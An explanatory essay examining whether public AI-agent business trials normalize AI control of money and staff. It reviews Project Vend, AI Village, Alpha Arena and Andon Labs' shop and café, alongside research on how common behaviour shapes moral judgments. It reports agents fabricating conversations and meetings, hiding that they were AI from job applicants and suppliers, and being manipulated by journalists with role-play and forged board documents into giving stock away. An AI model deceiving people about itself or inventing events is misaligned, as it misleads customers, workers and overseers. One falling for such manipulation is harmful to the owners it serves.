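# Do public experiments with AI agents make it normal for AI to handle money and people?

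## The experiments and the objection to them

Since early 2025, a few companies and at least one nonprofit have publicly let AI agents run shops, raise money for charity, trade cryptocurrency and hire staff, all with real money. The trials are small; the best known is a gift shop in San Francisco with a handful of employees. But they have attracted front-page coverage, and critics object that friendly experiments get the public and regulators used to AI acting on its own in the economy, which prepares the way for commercial agents. The people who run the trials answer that small public tests are the responsible choice when the alternative is deployment that nobody hears about.

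### Agents, simulations and field experiments

An AI agent is an AI model that someone has given tools and a goal, and that takes many steps without a person dictating each one. A language model on its own only produces text, but tools turn that text into action. With a browser the model can look up suppliers, with an email account it can write to them, and with a payment card it can buy from them. Software returns the result of each action to the model, which then produces the next action, until the agent finishes the job or a person stops it.

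A clear example is the shop in *Project Vend*, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ran in its San Francisco office in 2025 with Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents. The experimenters told the model that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, message customers on Slack (a workplace chat program), change prices at the checkout and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text that a model can process at one time. Its email tool could not send real email, and the experimenters did not tell the model that the "wholesalers" it wrote to were Andon Labs staff.

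Agents differ in how much they do alone, and outsiders find this hard to judge. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* is a post that the San Francisco shop's agent generated in reply to sceptics. It describes dozens of daily decisions, including pricing, orders, staff schedules and contact with vendors, most of them made without human input. It also mentions a "Board" that the agent consults about broken tools and strategic doubts. An SFGate reporter who visited the shop, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), came away thinking that humans still had to rubber-stamp every decision. This disagreement matters for the objection because, if staff quietly approve or correct what the agent does, visitors and readers are getting used to a degree of independence that they have not seen.

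A field experiment, or trial, tests an agent among real people, money and institutions. A simulation replaces these with software. Andon Labs also builds simulations. The conference organiser AI Engineer describes a current one, Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs an imaginary business for a year, negotiates with suppliers, copes with disruptions, and receives a score that depends on its closing bank balance. Simulations are cheap, researchers can repeat them with many models under the same conditions, and nobody outside loses money or time if a model misbehaves. But they contain only the situations their designers thought of. Anthropic opened a real shop because the economic usefulness of models depends on their working for days or weeks without human intervention, and because it is unclear how simulation results carry over to the physical world. Employees at the office shop immediately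 tried to make the agent misbehave, and one person's joking request for a tungsten cube started a run of orders for metal objects, which few designers of a simulated snack business would have thought to include.

This realism makes the experiments less rigorous. Andon Market is a single shop, with no matching human-managed shop for comparison. Some customers come because an AI runs the place, so its sales partly reflect curiosity. The SFGate reporter complained that nobody had set up the experiment to yield proper results. Unlike a simulation, a field experiment also affects bystanders who never agreed to take part, such as a supplier, an official or the recipient of an email.

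### The main trials

Andon Labs is involved in most of these experiments. Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded the company, which went through the startup programme Y Combinator in the winter of 2024. Anthropic calls it an AI safety evaluation company. In recruitment text on Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page, the company says it builds "Safe Autonomous Organizations without humans in the loop" and counts the vending machine in Anthropic's office as the first. Because the company both tests how far agents can be trusted with a business and builds businesses for them to run, critics may see its experiments as promotion.

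*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), recounts how the nonprofit Sage started its AI Village in April 2025 with four agents, a computer, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. Sage has changed the goal several times since. Each agent has a Google Workspace account and can write to anyone whose address it finds. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told Willison in a reply that Sage wants to learn how well agents handle real tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organising an event, and that they cannot attempt these without contact with the outside world. Other experiments are trading contests, such as Alpha Arena, in which the company Nof1 gave AI models real money to trade cryptocurrency.

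Andon Market went further than any of these in giving an agent authority over people. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report, the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave the agent, Luna, a debit card and told it to turn a profit. blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company's blog as saying that it handed the rest over to Luna to "do whatever it wanted with it". Luna found painters and contractors, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) called the result "part store and part social experiment". To suit the experiment, the founders left price tags off the goods, so customers have to pick up a telephone receiver and ask the agent.

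Not everyone knew what they were dealing with. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian financial newspaper, reported that the agent did not introduce itself as an AI to suppliers or job candidates, and revealed it only under pressure, for instance when a candidate asked it to turn on its camera. The local press learned the same fact from a press release. (The newspaper puts the inauguration on 1 April 2026; the Times dates the opening to 10 April.)

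The same company opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April with Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini model. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona had a budget of $21,000 and authority to hire staff and order stock. Mona also arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and secured permits for outdoor seating. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café was still open in November 2026 but was not making a profit.

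In the newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most money. Under the terms Faisal (2026) gives in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, three models each run five businesses without human help.

| Trial | Date | Operator | What the agent controlled | Who was exposed to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Spring 2025 | Anthropic with Andon Labs | Stock, prices, orders and customer messages in an office shop | Anthropic employees; in a later version, Wall Street Journal reporters |
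| AI Village | From April 2025 | Sage | Computers, a group chat and email accounts, in pursuit of goals that Sage sets | Charities, journalists, programmers and other recipients of email |
| Alpha Arena | Autumn 2025 | Nof1 | Cryptocurrency trading accounts | Other traders in the same market |
| Project Deal | Published 2026 | Anthropic | Buying, selling and haggling on behalf of employees | Anthropic employees who took part |
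| Andon Market | From April 2026 | Andon Labs | $100,000, a debit card, stock, prices, hiring and schedules | Job applicants, staff, suppliers and customers |
| Andon Café | From April 2026 | Andon Labs | $21,000, hiring, orders and permit applications | Baristas, wholesalers, officials and customers |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | From 30 November 2026 | Andon Labs | 15 businesses, each with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card | Customers of the businesses |

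The agents have gained more contact with outsiders, though not in every experiment. In Project Vend, the agent dealt over Slack with employees of Anthropic, which made the model, and could email only Andon Labs. A year later, agents were advertising jobs and applying for permits. But Project Deal involved only Anthropic staff, and the newest trial's rules forbid unprompted messages to strangers.

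### The charge in five steps

The objection to these trials is that they normalize letting AI handle money and people. To normalize a practice is to make it seem ordinary, and so acceptable, without new reasons in its favour.

1. The trials portray AI control of money and people as ordinary, charming or inevitable.
2. Exposure to the trials makes the public more accepting of such control.
3. Regulators adapt to what already exists, instead of deciding beforehand whether to allow it.
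4. The acceptance carries over from small experimental agents to commercial ones.
5. That acceptance is unwarranted: it goes further than the evidence on reliability, accountability and consent supports.

Critics have made parts of this argument. The full version is a reconstruction that combines their separate complaints and adds the steps needed to reach the conclusion.

The charge does not depend on anyone's motives. An operator who wants to warn the public could still make AI employers seem normal by running a pleasant shop, and a cynical publicity stunt might change nobody's mind. Evidence that public opinion has not moved would weaken the charge but not defeat it, because regulators might give way to established businesses even while the public stays hostile. The charge does require that the acceptance be unwarranted, since people also got used to cash machines and to lifts without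 attendants, and hardly anyone regards that as a harm.

### Who holds which step

The most common complaints are about how the experiments are portrayed. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees "no clear purpose" for Andon Market except as a marketing tool for the startup behind it, and admits that his own coverage serves the company's interests. Online commenters called the store an advertisement, and one remarked that people who dislike a possible future do not usually try to be the first to build it.

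Critics of the experiments can point to some evidence. On Andon Market's home page, the motto "The most human kind of store" is signed "Luna, Owner", and a banner lists the newspapers and broadcasters that have covered the shop. Sherwood News interviewed Luna about the business much as it might interview a human shopkeeper. The agents' failures also attract attention. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and that the baristas put such purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame". This kind of coverage may not help the image of AI managers, however. The Times reporter suggested that people who fear for their jobs might find Luna's mistakes reassuring.

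The operators do more than the press to make AI's replacement of businesses sound inevitable. At a conference covered by Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*), Petersson estimated that AI was zero years from completely replacing a vending machine company, perhaps two from replacing something like Walmart, and perhaps five from replacing health care.

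The critics largely assume the effect of exposure instead of arguing for it. Barmann's unease about giving the store more publicity makes most sense if publicity changes minds, but he offers no evidence that it does. One online commenter predicted the reverse, that shoppers would avoid the store once they knew an AI ran it.

None of these critics makes the claim about regulators, which is included in the reconstruction because the charge concerns rules as well as opinions. The nearest thing to evidence for it is Petersson's account, presented as a success, of how the Stockholm café drew scrutiny from Sweden's labour protection authorities and passed their inspection. This shows that a business with an AI manager fitted under existing rules, but not that anyone relaxed the rules to accommodate it.

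Barmann writes that the store may be a stunt but "could also be a harbinger" of what happens at ordinary businesses. Andon Labs gave this some support in September 2026, when it announced that it was opening Pion, the platform on which it runs its own trials, to outside users. Pion is still a research preview with a waiting list, however, and the company presents it as a way to run many more experiments. Petersson has also advised large companies to let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the firm, to find out how close they are to replacement. There is good evidence, then, that the software is moving from the trials towards the market, but it is harder to establish whether public acceptance is moving with it.

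Willison comes closest to saying that the acceptance is unwarranted, since he objects to agents taking up strangers' time without human review, meaning a person's approval before an agent's action takes effect. Some online commenters worry about accountability. Andon Labs had promised that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but the commenters argued that livelihoods do depend on the agent's judgment if it can dismiss people, and that the experiment shows less than the company suggests if staff vet its decisions. Petersson shares some of this unease. In remarks to Inc. that Barmann quotes, he warned that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless in pursuit of goals, and that letting such models fire people may lead to "a future humans don't want to live in". He and the critics disagree more about whether running the shop is a sensible response to the danger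 than about the danger itself.

Andon Labs defends the experiments on its blog, which Il Sole 24 Ore quotes. It argues that AI-run businesses will come in any case, and that it would rather get there first, while monitoring every interaction and measuring how much autonomy an agent can responsibly hold. On this view, the alternative to a visible trial is that companies use AI systems on people without telling them and leave no public record of how the systems perform.

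## What "normalizing" means

People use "normalize" to mean several things, some of them harmless. In the charge against agent trials, it means that people become more accepting, but not because they have new reasons to. Someone who gets used to reading about AI shopkeepers but still opposes them has not normalized them, because their acceptance has not risen. Neither has someone who drops their opposition after studying a shop's accounts, because the accounts gave them a reason. The charge concerns people who once found the idea of an AI employer strange and no longer do, even though they have learned nothing new about how well such employers perform or how they treat staff.

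### What normalization is not

Informing people means giving them facts that bear on whether a practice is a good one, and such facts can move opinion either way. The news that the Stockholm café is not making a profit is one example. What other people do is also information, which makes informing hard to separate from normalizing. McDonald and Crandall (2015) note that conformity to common behaviour is called "informational social influence", and that the resulting attitudes count as genuine, whereas attitudes formed under group pressure are often conflicted. If most restaurants in a town drop a supplier, another owner has some reason to be wary of it, because the others tried the supplier and were free to keep it. One AI-run shop that its founders opened as an experiment is not evidence of this kind, because its existence shows only that somebody was willing to try.

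Advertising is defined by its purpose, which is to sell something, and audiences often discount it for that reason. Normalization is an effect, and a documentary or a joke can produce it as easily as a commercial can. If Andon Market is a marketing tool, as Barmann suspects, it might win customers for Andon Labs without changing anyone's view of AI employers, or it might make such employers seem ordinary without winning any customers.

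To legitimize a practice is to give reasons for it or to secure official approval. Andon Labs gave reasons when it defended its experiments on its blog, and the Stockholm café gained some official approval when it passed a labour inspection. Critics can rebut a bad argument or ask what an inspector checked, but they have nothing to rebut when a practice simply comes to seem normal.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase "the normalization of deviance" describes something that happens inside an organisation, so it differs from the normalizing discussed here, though the two sound alike. Vaughan developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. The rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets, called O-rings, had a known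 flaw, which engineers tried to fix with heat-resistant putty. Because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to regard the flaw as an acceptable risk. In the hours before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers overruled them. The shuttle launched at 36°F, and all seven crew members died.

Vaughan expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules, but she found an organisation that consistently followed its own decision-making procedure. University of Chicago Press' *The Normalization of Deviance* quotes the writer Jerry Useem, who stresses that the engineers and managers were not just acting as if nothing was wrong: "They believed it."

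NASA's staff had a standard, saw repeated departures from it, and relaxed it. The public has no established standard for AI shopkeepers and sees few of their errors, so Vaughan's idea fits the operators of trials better than their audience. Staff who watch an agent misorder stock every week may stop treating the mistakes as a warning, particularly if the shop survives each time, and may pass on that relaxed view in their cheerful public accounts. That would be a different failing from the one in the charge. Anyone trying to establish it would need the operators' internal records, as Vaughan needed NASA's.

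### How "common" turns into "right"

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of norm that help explain how a practice might become acceptable just by seeming ordinary. Descriptive norms are beliefs about what people commonly do, while injunctive norms are beliefs about what people ought to do, which researchers often measure by asking what other people approve of. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) argued for separating the two because they sometimes conflict, as in a park where everyone litters and everyone disapproves of littering.

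Most people do not sharply separate what is common from what is right. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas used a test of automatic associations and found that people strongly associate "common" with "moral". Their participants also inferred what people ought to do from what people usually do, and confused the two when recalling them.

The word "normal" itself combines them. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television that a person watches in a day. About a third of the participants estimated the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount, and a third said what amount was normal. In 14 of the 20 cases the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal. Some of their results:

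| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 5.37 | 7.31 | 6.77 |
| Percentage of students who cheat in an exam | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 |
| Percentage of middle school students who are bullied | 27.59 | 2.31 | 27.26 |
| Minutes that a doctor runs late | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 |

The ideal does not always have much effect on what people consider normal. Participants put the normal rate of exam cheating at less than half the average rate, but they said a normal doctor runs slightly later than an average one.

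To find out whether ideals cause this difference, Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar". They showed 302 people a hundred stagnars of different lengths for a second each, with a letter grade for how well each one worked, and varied both the average length and the length that earned the best grade. Some participants then used a slider to make a normal stagnar, and both the average length and the best length influenced their answers. Others made an average stagnar, and their answers did not shift towards the best length, so the effect on "normal" did not come from misremembering the average.

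If normality is such a blend, then calling AI managers "normal" already implies some approval, and critics are right to care about the word. But in these experiments people's ideals shaped what they called normal. For the charge to hold, the reverse must also happen, so that people come to think a practice is good because it seems normal. Bear and Knobe did not test this. They describe research on children that suggests such an effect, but say it is much weaker in adults, if it exists at all. In a newspaper essay, reprinted by Gulf News as *Caught in the normalisation trap*, they made a bolder claim, that as Donald Trump repeated his once outlandish actions, they would come to seem more normal and therefore less bad. They added that people can still separate the typical from the good if they make the effort.

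*The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) provides more direct evidence. It reports nine experiments on whether how common a behaviour is changes how moral people think it is. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017), participants watched other people play a public goods game, in which each player receives money and decides how much to invest for the group's benefit and how much to keep. After every round, the participants judged the players' choices as right or wrong and said whether those choices deserved a financial penalty. The experimenters varied whether generous or selfish choices were common.

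Participants judged generosity more moral than selfishness, but they judged both more moral, and less deserving of a penalty, when most players behaved that way. How common selfishness was also affected how willing they were to spend their own money on punishing it. Andreas Olsson, who led the research, told Karolinska Institutet that the idea that common behavior is more moral rests on "flawed logic that confuses facts with moral values". *Common Actions Normalize Inequality in Third-party Morality* extends the result to unfair outcomes. In its three experiments with 905 people, participants judged the same unequal payoffs less harshly when they came from a common action than from a rare one.

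Outside such games, the effect on people's own morals looks weaker. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,671 people, using everyday behaviours such as talking in a library, cheating on a test and stealing a coworker's lunch. In five of the studies, participants rated each behaviour, read a short story in which either 20% or 80% of people did it, and rated it again. In the pooled results for the bad behaviours, learning that a behaviour was common raised participants' belief that others approve of it by 0.81 standard deviations and their belief that others think it moral by 0.47. Their own view of whether it was moral moved by 0.007, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

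A person who reads that many firms have AI managers may conclude that everyone else is comfortable with them and stay quiet. That could weaken opposition even if the person's own moral outlook hasn't changed. The games may have had a larger effect because players' choices in a laboratory are unfamiliar, whereas people already have firm views on stealing lunches. If so, AI managers are probably more like the games, since few people have had long to form a view of them.

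In Deutchman and colleagues' studies, learning that a behaviour was common made participants' own moral views of it more favourable when it concerned fairness or convention, but not harm. The differences were small, a few points on a 100-point scale. If the pattern holds for AI, trials should normalize an agent that sets prices more easily than one that fires people.

A bigger problem for the charge is that AI-run shops are not common. In the same studies, participants who learned that only 20% of people did something became slightly less inclined to think that others approved of it. AI-run shops are far rarer than that, so this evidence suggests that a truthful report that one gift shop in San Francisco has an AI manager should, if anything, make AI managers seem less acceptable.

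Trials could get round this in two ways. Operators could persuade people that AI-run businesses will soon be common, as Petersson's predictions about vending companies and Walmart might. Or a trial could present its AI manager as unremarkable, however rare AI managers are. Bear and Knobe suggest that people learn what is normal partly in this way. They give the example of the television comedy "Modern Family", which could make homosexuality seem more normal to viewers without changing their beliefs about how common it is. The suggestion is plausible, but they did not test it.

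It may also matter whose behaviour is common. Goldring and Heiphetz, in *Sensitivity to Ingroup and Outgroup Norms*, found that participants expected a person to draw moral conclusions from what was common in that person's own group, but not in another group. People who see San Francisco's startups as a separate group might not draw moral conclusions from what is common there.

### When acceptance is unwarranted

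Acceptance is unwarranted if it would not change with the evidence on reliability, accountability and consent. For example, a visitor might leave Andon Market happy for AI to run shops. They might then learn that staff corrected most of the agent's orders, that nobody could say who must compensate a worker whom the agent wrongly dismissed, or that job applicants did not know they were dealing with an AI. If none of this could change the visitor's mind, their acceptance does not rest on evidence.

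The test applies separately to each power an agent is given and to each set of conditions it works in. Good evidence that an agent orders stock competently does not support letting it fire people. The shuttle's safe returns were evidence about launches in similar weather, but NASA later launched in colder weather. Likewise, an agent's good months in a gift shop are mainly evidence about how it performs in gift shops.

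Opponents of AI managers can also fail the test if they reject such managers only because they are unusual. They too are then using how common something is as a substitute for reasons. People are used to human managers because nearly all managers are human, but familiarity is no better an argument for human managers than for AI ones.

### Four hard cases

A trial that fails in public and lowers acceptance has not normalized anything, however many people heard of it. But a reader might conclude from the 120 eggs at the Stockholm café that the model needs improvement, and stop asking whether software should have authority over baristas at all. That reader would have less confidence in current agents but be more accepting of software managing people. A survey would miss this if it measured only whether people think AI managers are any good.

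A trial that succeeds and persuades people for good reasons does not normalize anything, even if the operator hoped for that result. If Andon Labs published a year of the shop's accounts along with every human correction, and readers concluded from these records that agents can manage stock, their acceptance would be warranted. It would not be warranted to conclude from the same records that agents should hire staff, because they would contain no evidence about hiring.

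Jokes are a harder case. People can laugh at an office shop that stocks tungsten cubes without committing themselves to anything. Andon Market's motto about being the most human kind of store is a gentler joke about a more serious matter, since Luna has authority over employees. The joke contains no evidence that Luna should have that authority, so if it makes people more accepting of it, that is pure normalization. It may not have that effect. Mockery can also lower a manager's standing, and the baristas' "Hall of Shame" is hardly an endorsement of their manager.

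Readers of a news report that criticises a trial learn both that such trials happen and that they are wrong. These two messages can interfere with each other. Deutchman and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to litter, in places where littering was already common, if there was a message against it. Criticism might backfire in the same way if it portrays AI managers as spreading quickly through the economy. An article that treats Andon Market as one odd shop runs less of this risk because it doesn't suggest that the practice is common. Barmann worries that his coverage helps the company. Calling the store a possible "harbinger" probably helps it more than describing what it sells.

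### Whether the charge could be proved wrong

Anyone can say that the makers of a new technology are normalizing it, so the claim alone proves nothing. People made the claim this loosely in a 2025 forum thread, carsyoursken's *Unauthorized Experiment on r/changemyview Involving AI-generated Comments*, which discussed a University of Zurich study in which researchers posted AI-written comments on Reddit without telling readers. One user complained that "the Overton window of AI-human interaction", meaning the range of conduct people will tolerate, was shifting under deliberate pressure. Another said that AI developers were trying to normalize collecting everyone's data. But Reddit's users did not know about the experiment while it ran, so it could not have made AI persuasion seem ordinary to them at the time. If it normalized anything, it did so through the later publicity, most of which was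 presumably hostile.

People do not get used to everything. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies and compared the answers with data from twenty years earlier. Norms had become more permissive overall, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. A claim that the public will come to accept AI managers is therefore a prediction that could prove wrong.

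The normalization claim fails most plainly if people who hear about the trials become no more accepting than similar people who do not, which opinion polls and experiments on repeated exposure could test. It also fails if acceptance grows but follows the evidence, rising after good results, falling after bad ones, and staying low for powers that no trial has tested. And it fails if arguments explain the change better than familiarity does. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) defends the theory that moral norms change because of arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, and tests it on 33 moral issues with survey data from 94 societies. If people come to accept AI managers because they are convinced that software discriminates less than human bosses do, critics will have to contest that belief on its merits.

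An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of three articles about the same AI-run shop: one reporting that the agent did well, one reporting that it did badly, and one describing the shop pleasantly without mentioning its performance. A fourth group would read about something else. If all three articles raised acceptance by the same amount, the critics would have strong evidence of normalization. If only the favourable results raised it, people would be learning from the trials.

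Critics also need to say how long the change should take. In computer simulations, Lindstrom and colleagues found that a population whose members treat common behaviour as moral can keep the same norms for a long time and then change them suddenly. Critics who set no deadline could therefore explain away any number of flat polls by saying the sudden change is still to come, which would make their charge as empty as the objection says.

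## What the trials showed about agents spending and earning money

The first claim in the normalization argument is that the trials portray AI control of money as ordinary, charming or inevitable. Project Vend, AI Village's fundraising, Alpha Arena and Project Deal all involved real money, but the agents had very different powers over it. Only Alpha Arena's trading agents could move funds without a person handling the payment.

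### Project Vend's first phase

For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to sell and set the prices at a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Andon Labs staff stocked it.

The shop lost money, largely because Claudius agreed to what customers asked for. Employees talked it into discount codes over Slack, and it gave away items including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% employee discount, it announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and a large order of cubes sold at a loss caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack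 of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too eager to please, and expected better instructions and tools to help. Anthropic had no such explanation for an episode that began on 31 March, when Claudius described a conversation with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then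 wrote a note about a meeting with security that never took place, at which it had supposedly learned that the episode was an April Fool's joke, and went back to selling snacks.

Anthropic concluded from the episode that if many businesses relied on agents built on similar models, the agents might go wrong for similar reasons, with cascading effects.

In the least flattering of the operators' reports, Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". But it wrote in the same post that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", because most of the failures looked fixable and an AI would only have to match human performance at a lower cost.

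### The second phase

For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the experimenters switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They gave Claudius a customer database, a browser for comparing suppliers and an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item. They told it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

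Anthropic gave much of the credit to the new procedures, and less to a second agent, "Seymour Cash", which it had appointed chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots, and this matters for any company that plans to have one AI check another's spending.

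The shop's customers, Anthropic's employees, had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. This made the agent's job easier, so better models do not explain all of the improvement in its results.

People still supervised the money. Anthropic withheld access to a payment interface so that Claudius had to check with a human before every purchase. Employees also caught mistakes that no procedure covered. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When asked whether the agent was ready to run a vending machine in other workplaces, Anthropic answered "Not quite" and said its agents still needed a great deal of human support.

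### The newsroom machine

Anthropic lent a machine to The Wall Street Journal in November 2025 because the novelty of tricking Claudius was wearing off among its own staff. Stern (2025) describes the trial in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The machine was a cabinet with a refrigerator attached and had no sensors or locks. Customers paid on an honour system, and Stern loaded the snacks and recorded the stock.

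Nearly 70 journalists joined the chat with the agent, which ran on the old Sonnet 3.7 model. One of them, Katherine Long, took more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all. Another journalist cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red, though the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

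Anthropic then installed Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. They refused requests for lower prices until Long produced a forged company document and minutes of an invented board meeting at which the board suspended Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. Cash accepted the suspension, and everything was free again.

The test was harsher than what most vending machines face, because dozens of reporters were trying to ruin the business. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long history of messages had crowded out the agent's goals. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests models, said the model had fewer guardrails than the versions sold to customers. But an agent with a larger budget would attract people with more to gain than free snacks, and forging documents is an ordinary form of fraud.

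Stern considered the experiment a complete disaster. Graham thought it showed enormous progress, because earlier models would have done far worse, and he expected a model like Claudius to one day make its owner a lot of money.

### Raising money for charity

AI Village's agents asked for donations but did not hold the money, because donors gave through JustGiving, a fundraising website. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes the project's first 30 days, in 2025, when the agents worked about two hours a day. The group began with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. As newer models came out, Sage replaced all of these except Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

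The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Their appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, lists 17 supporters for the first campaign, 9 for the second, and a target of $3,500 for each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work, including setting up the first donation page and running a Twitter account. Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot. GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons Sage could not work out.

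Members of the public, who could talk to the agents while they worked, both helped and hindered them. One person told Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its thank-you email to a donor would not send because the model had invented the address. Others asked for computer games, travel plans and mathematics lessons. Sage's staff also stepped in, for example by urging the agents to stop writing progress reports and do something else.

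A repeat in 2026 suggests how much the audience had mattered. Sage used much more capable models, closed the chat to humans, and let the agents run for a similar number of hours. The agents made several websites, a quiz and a promotional video but raised only $510, about a quarter of the earlier sum. Tekofsky (2026) explains in *More capable AI, less money raised* that viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025, and that fewer people were excited to follow along this time. The agents also aimed most of their publicity at other AI agents, which presumably brought in few donors.

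Tekofsky's other explanation is that an AI-run fundraiser is less of a novelty now that people seriously use coding agents and chatbots at work. If she is right, agents have come to seem more ordinary, as critics fear, but more because people use AI products themselves than because of the trials. That familiarity would also have made people less generous towards the agents' fundraiser.

### Trading cryptocurrency

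Alpha Arena gave its agents the most direct control over money. Nof1 gave each of six models $10,000 to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Every two or three minutes, software sent each model recent prices and the state of its account, but no news, and the model replied with an order to buy, sell, hold or close a position. The models could bet on rising or falling prices and use leverage, which means taking a position larger than the money behind it.

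ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

(Other outlets put GPT-5's loss at 62% or 63%.) Together the models lost about $17,700 of their $60,000.

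Seventeen days were too few to tell skill from luck, mainly because of leverage. A trader with twentyfold leverage gains or loses 20% of the money behind a position when the price moves by 1%, so one or two large bets can determine a model's rank. In an example Nof1 published to illustrate how the agents trade, Claude used about $3,300 to buy some $67,000 worth of bitcoin. By 20 October its account stood at $12,296, slightly more than Qwen's winning balance, but two weeks later Claude had lost more than half of it.

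Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, published while the contest was running, warned that early successes might be luck. It listed the short period and small samples among the contest's flaws, and reported that rankings had varied from one test run to the next. Nof1 was more confident that the models behaved differently. For example, Qwen tended to take the largest positions, and Claude rarely bet on falling prices.

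Researchers can repeat simulated trading on past prices as often as they like, which is impossible with a live contest. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, did this with six models and US shares. Some runs of the same model differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance element in a model's answers. Two such runs ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models in the 2026 test period was 8.7 points, so chance alone could produce more than half of it. In 91 runs, no model earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain. Wang's agents traded once a week at most and could not bet on falling prices. Luck probably mattered more in Alpha Arena's leveraged market.

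Later contests are another reason to be cautious about the ranking. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a six-week live test in which Qwen came first again, with a return of nearly 10%, but DeepSeek fell from second place to last, losing 15.1%. Qwen's second win suggests some skill, although the model versions and markets differed. In a later round of Alpha Arena, eight models traded US technology stocks in four separate contests. ThinkAdvisor (2026), republishing a Bloomberg story, reports that they lost about a third of the money and that only six of the 32 results were profitable. The essay *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* calls the results of such bots so far "indistinguishable from random".

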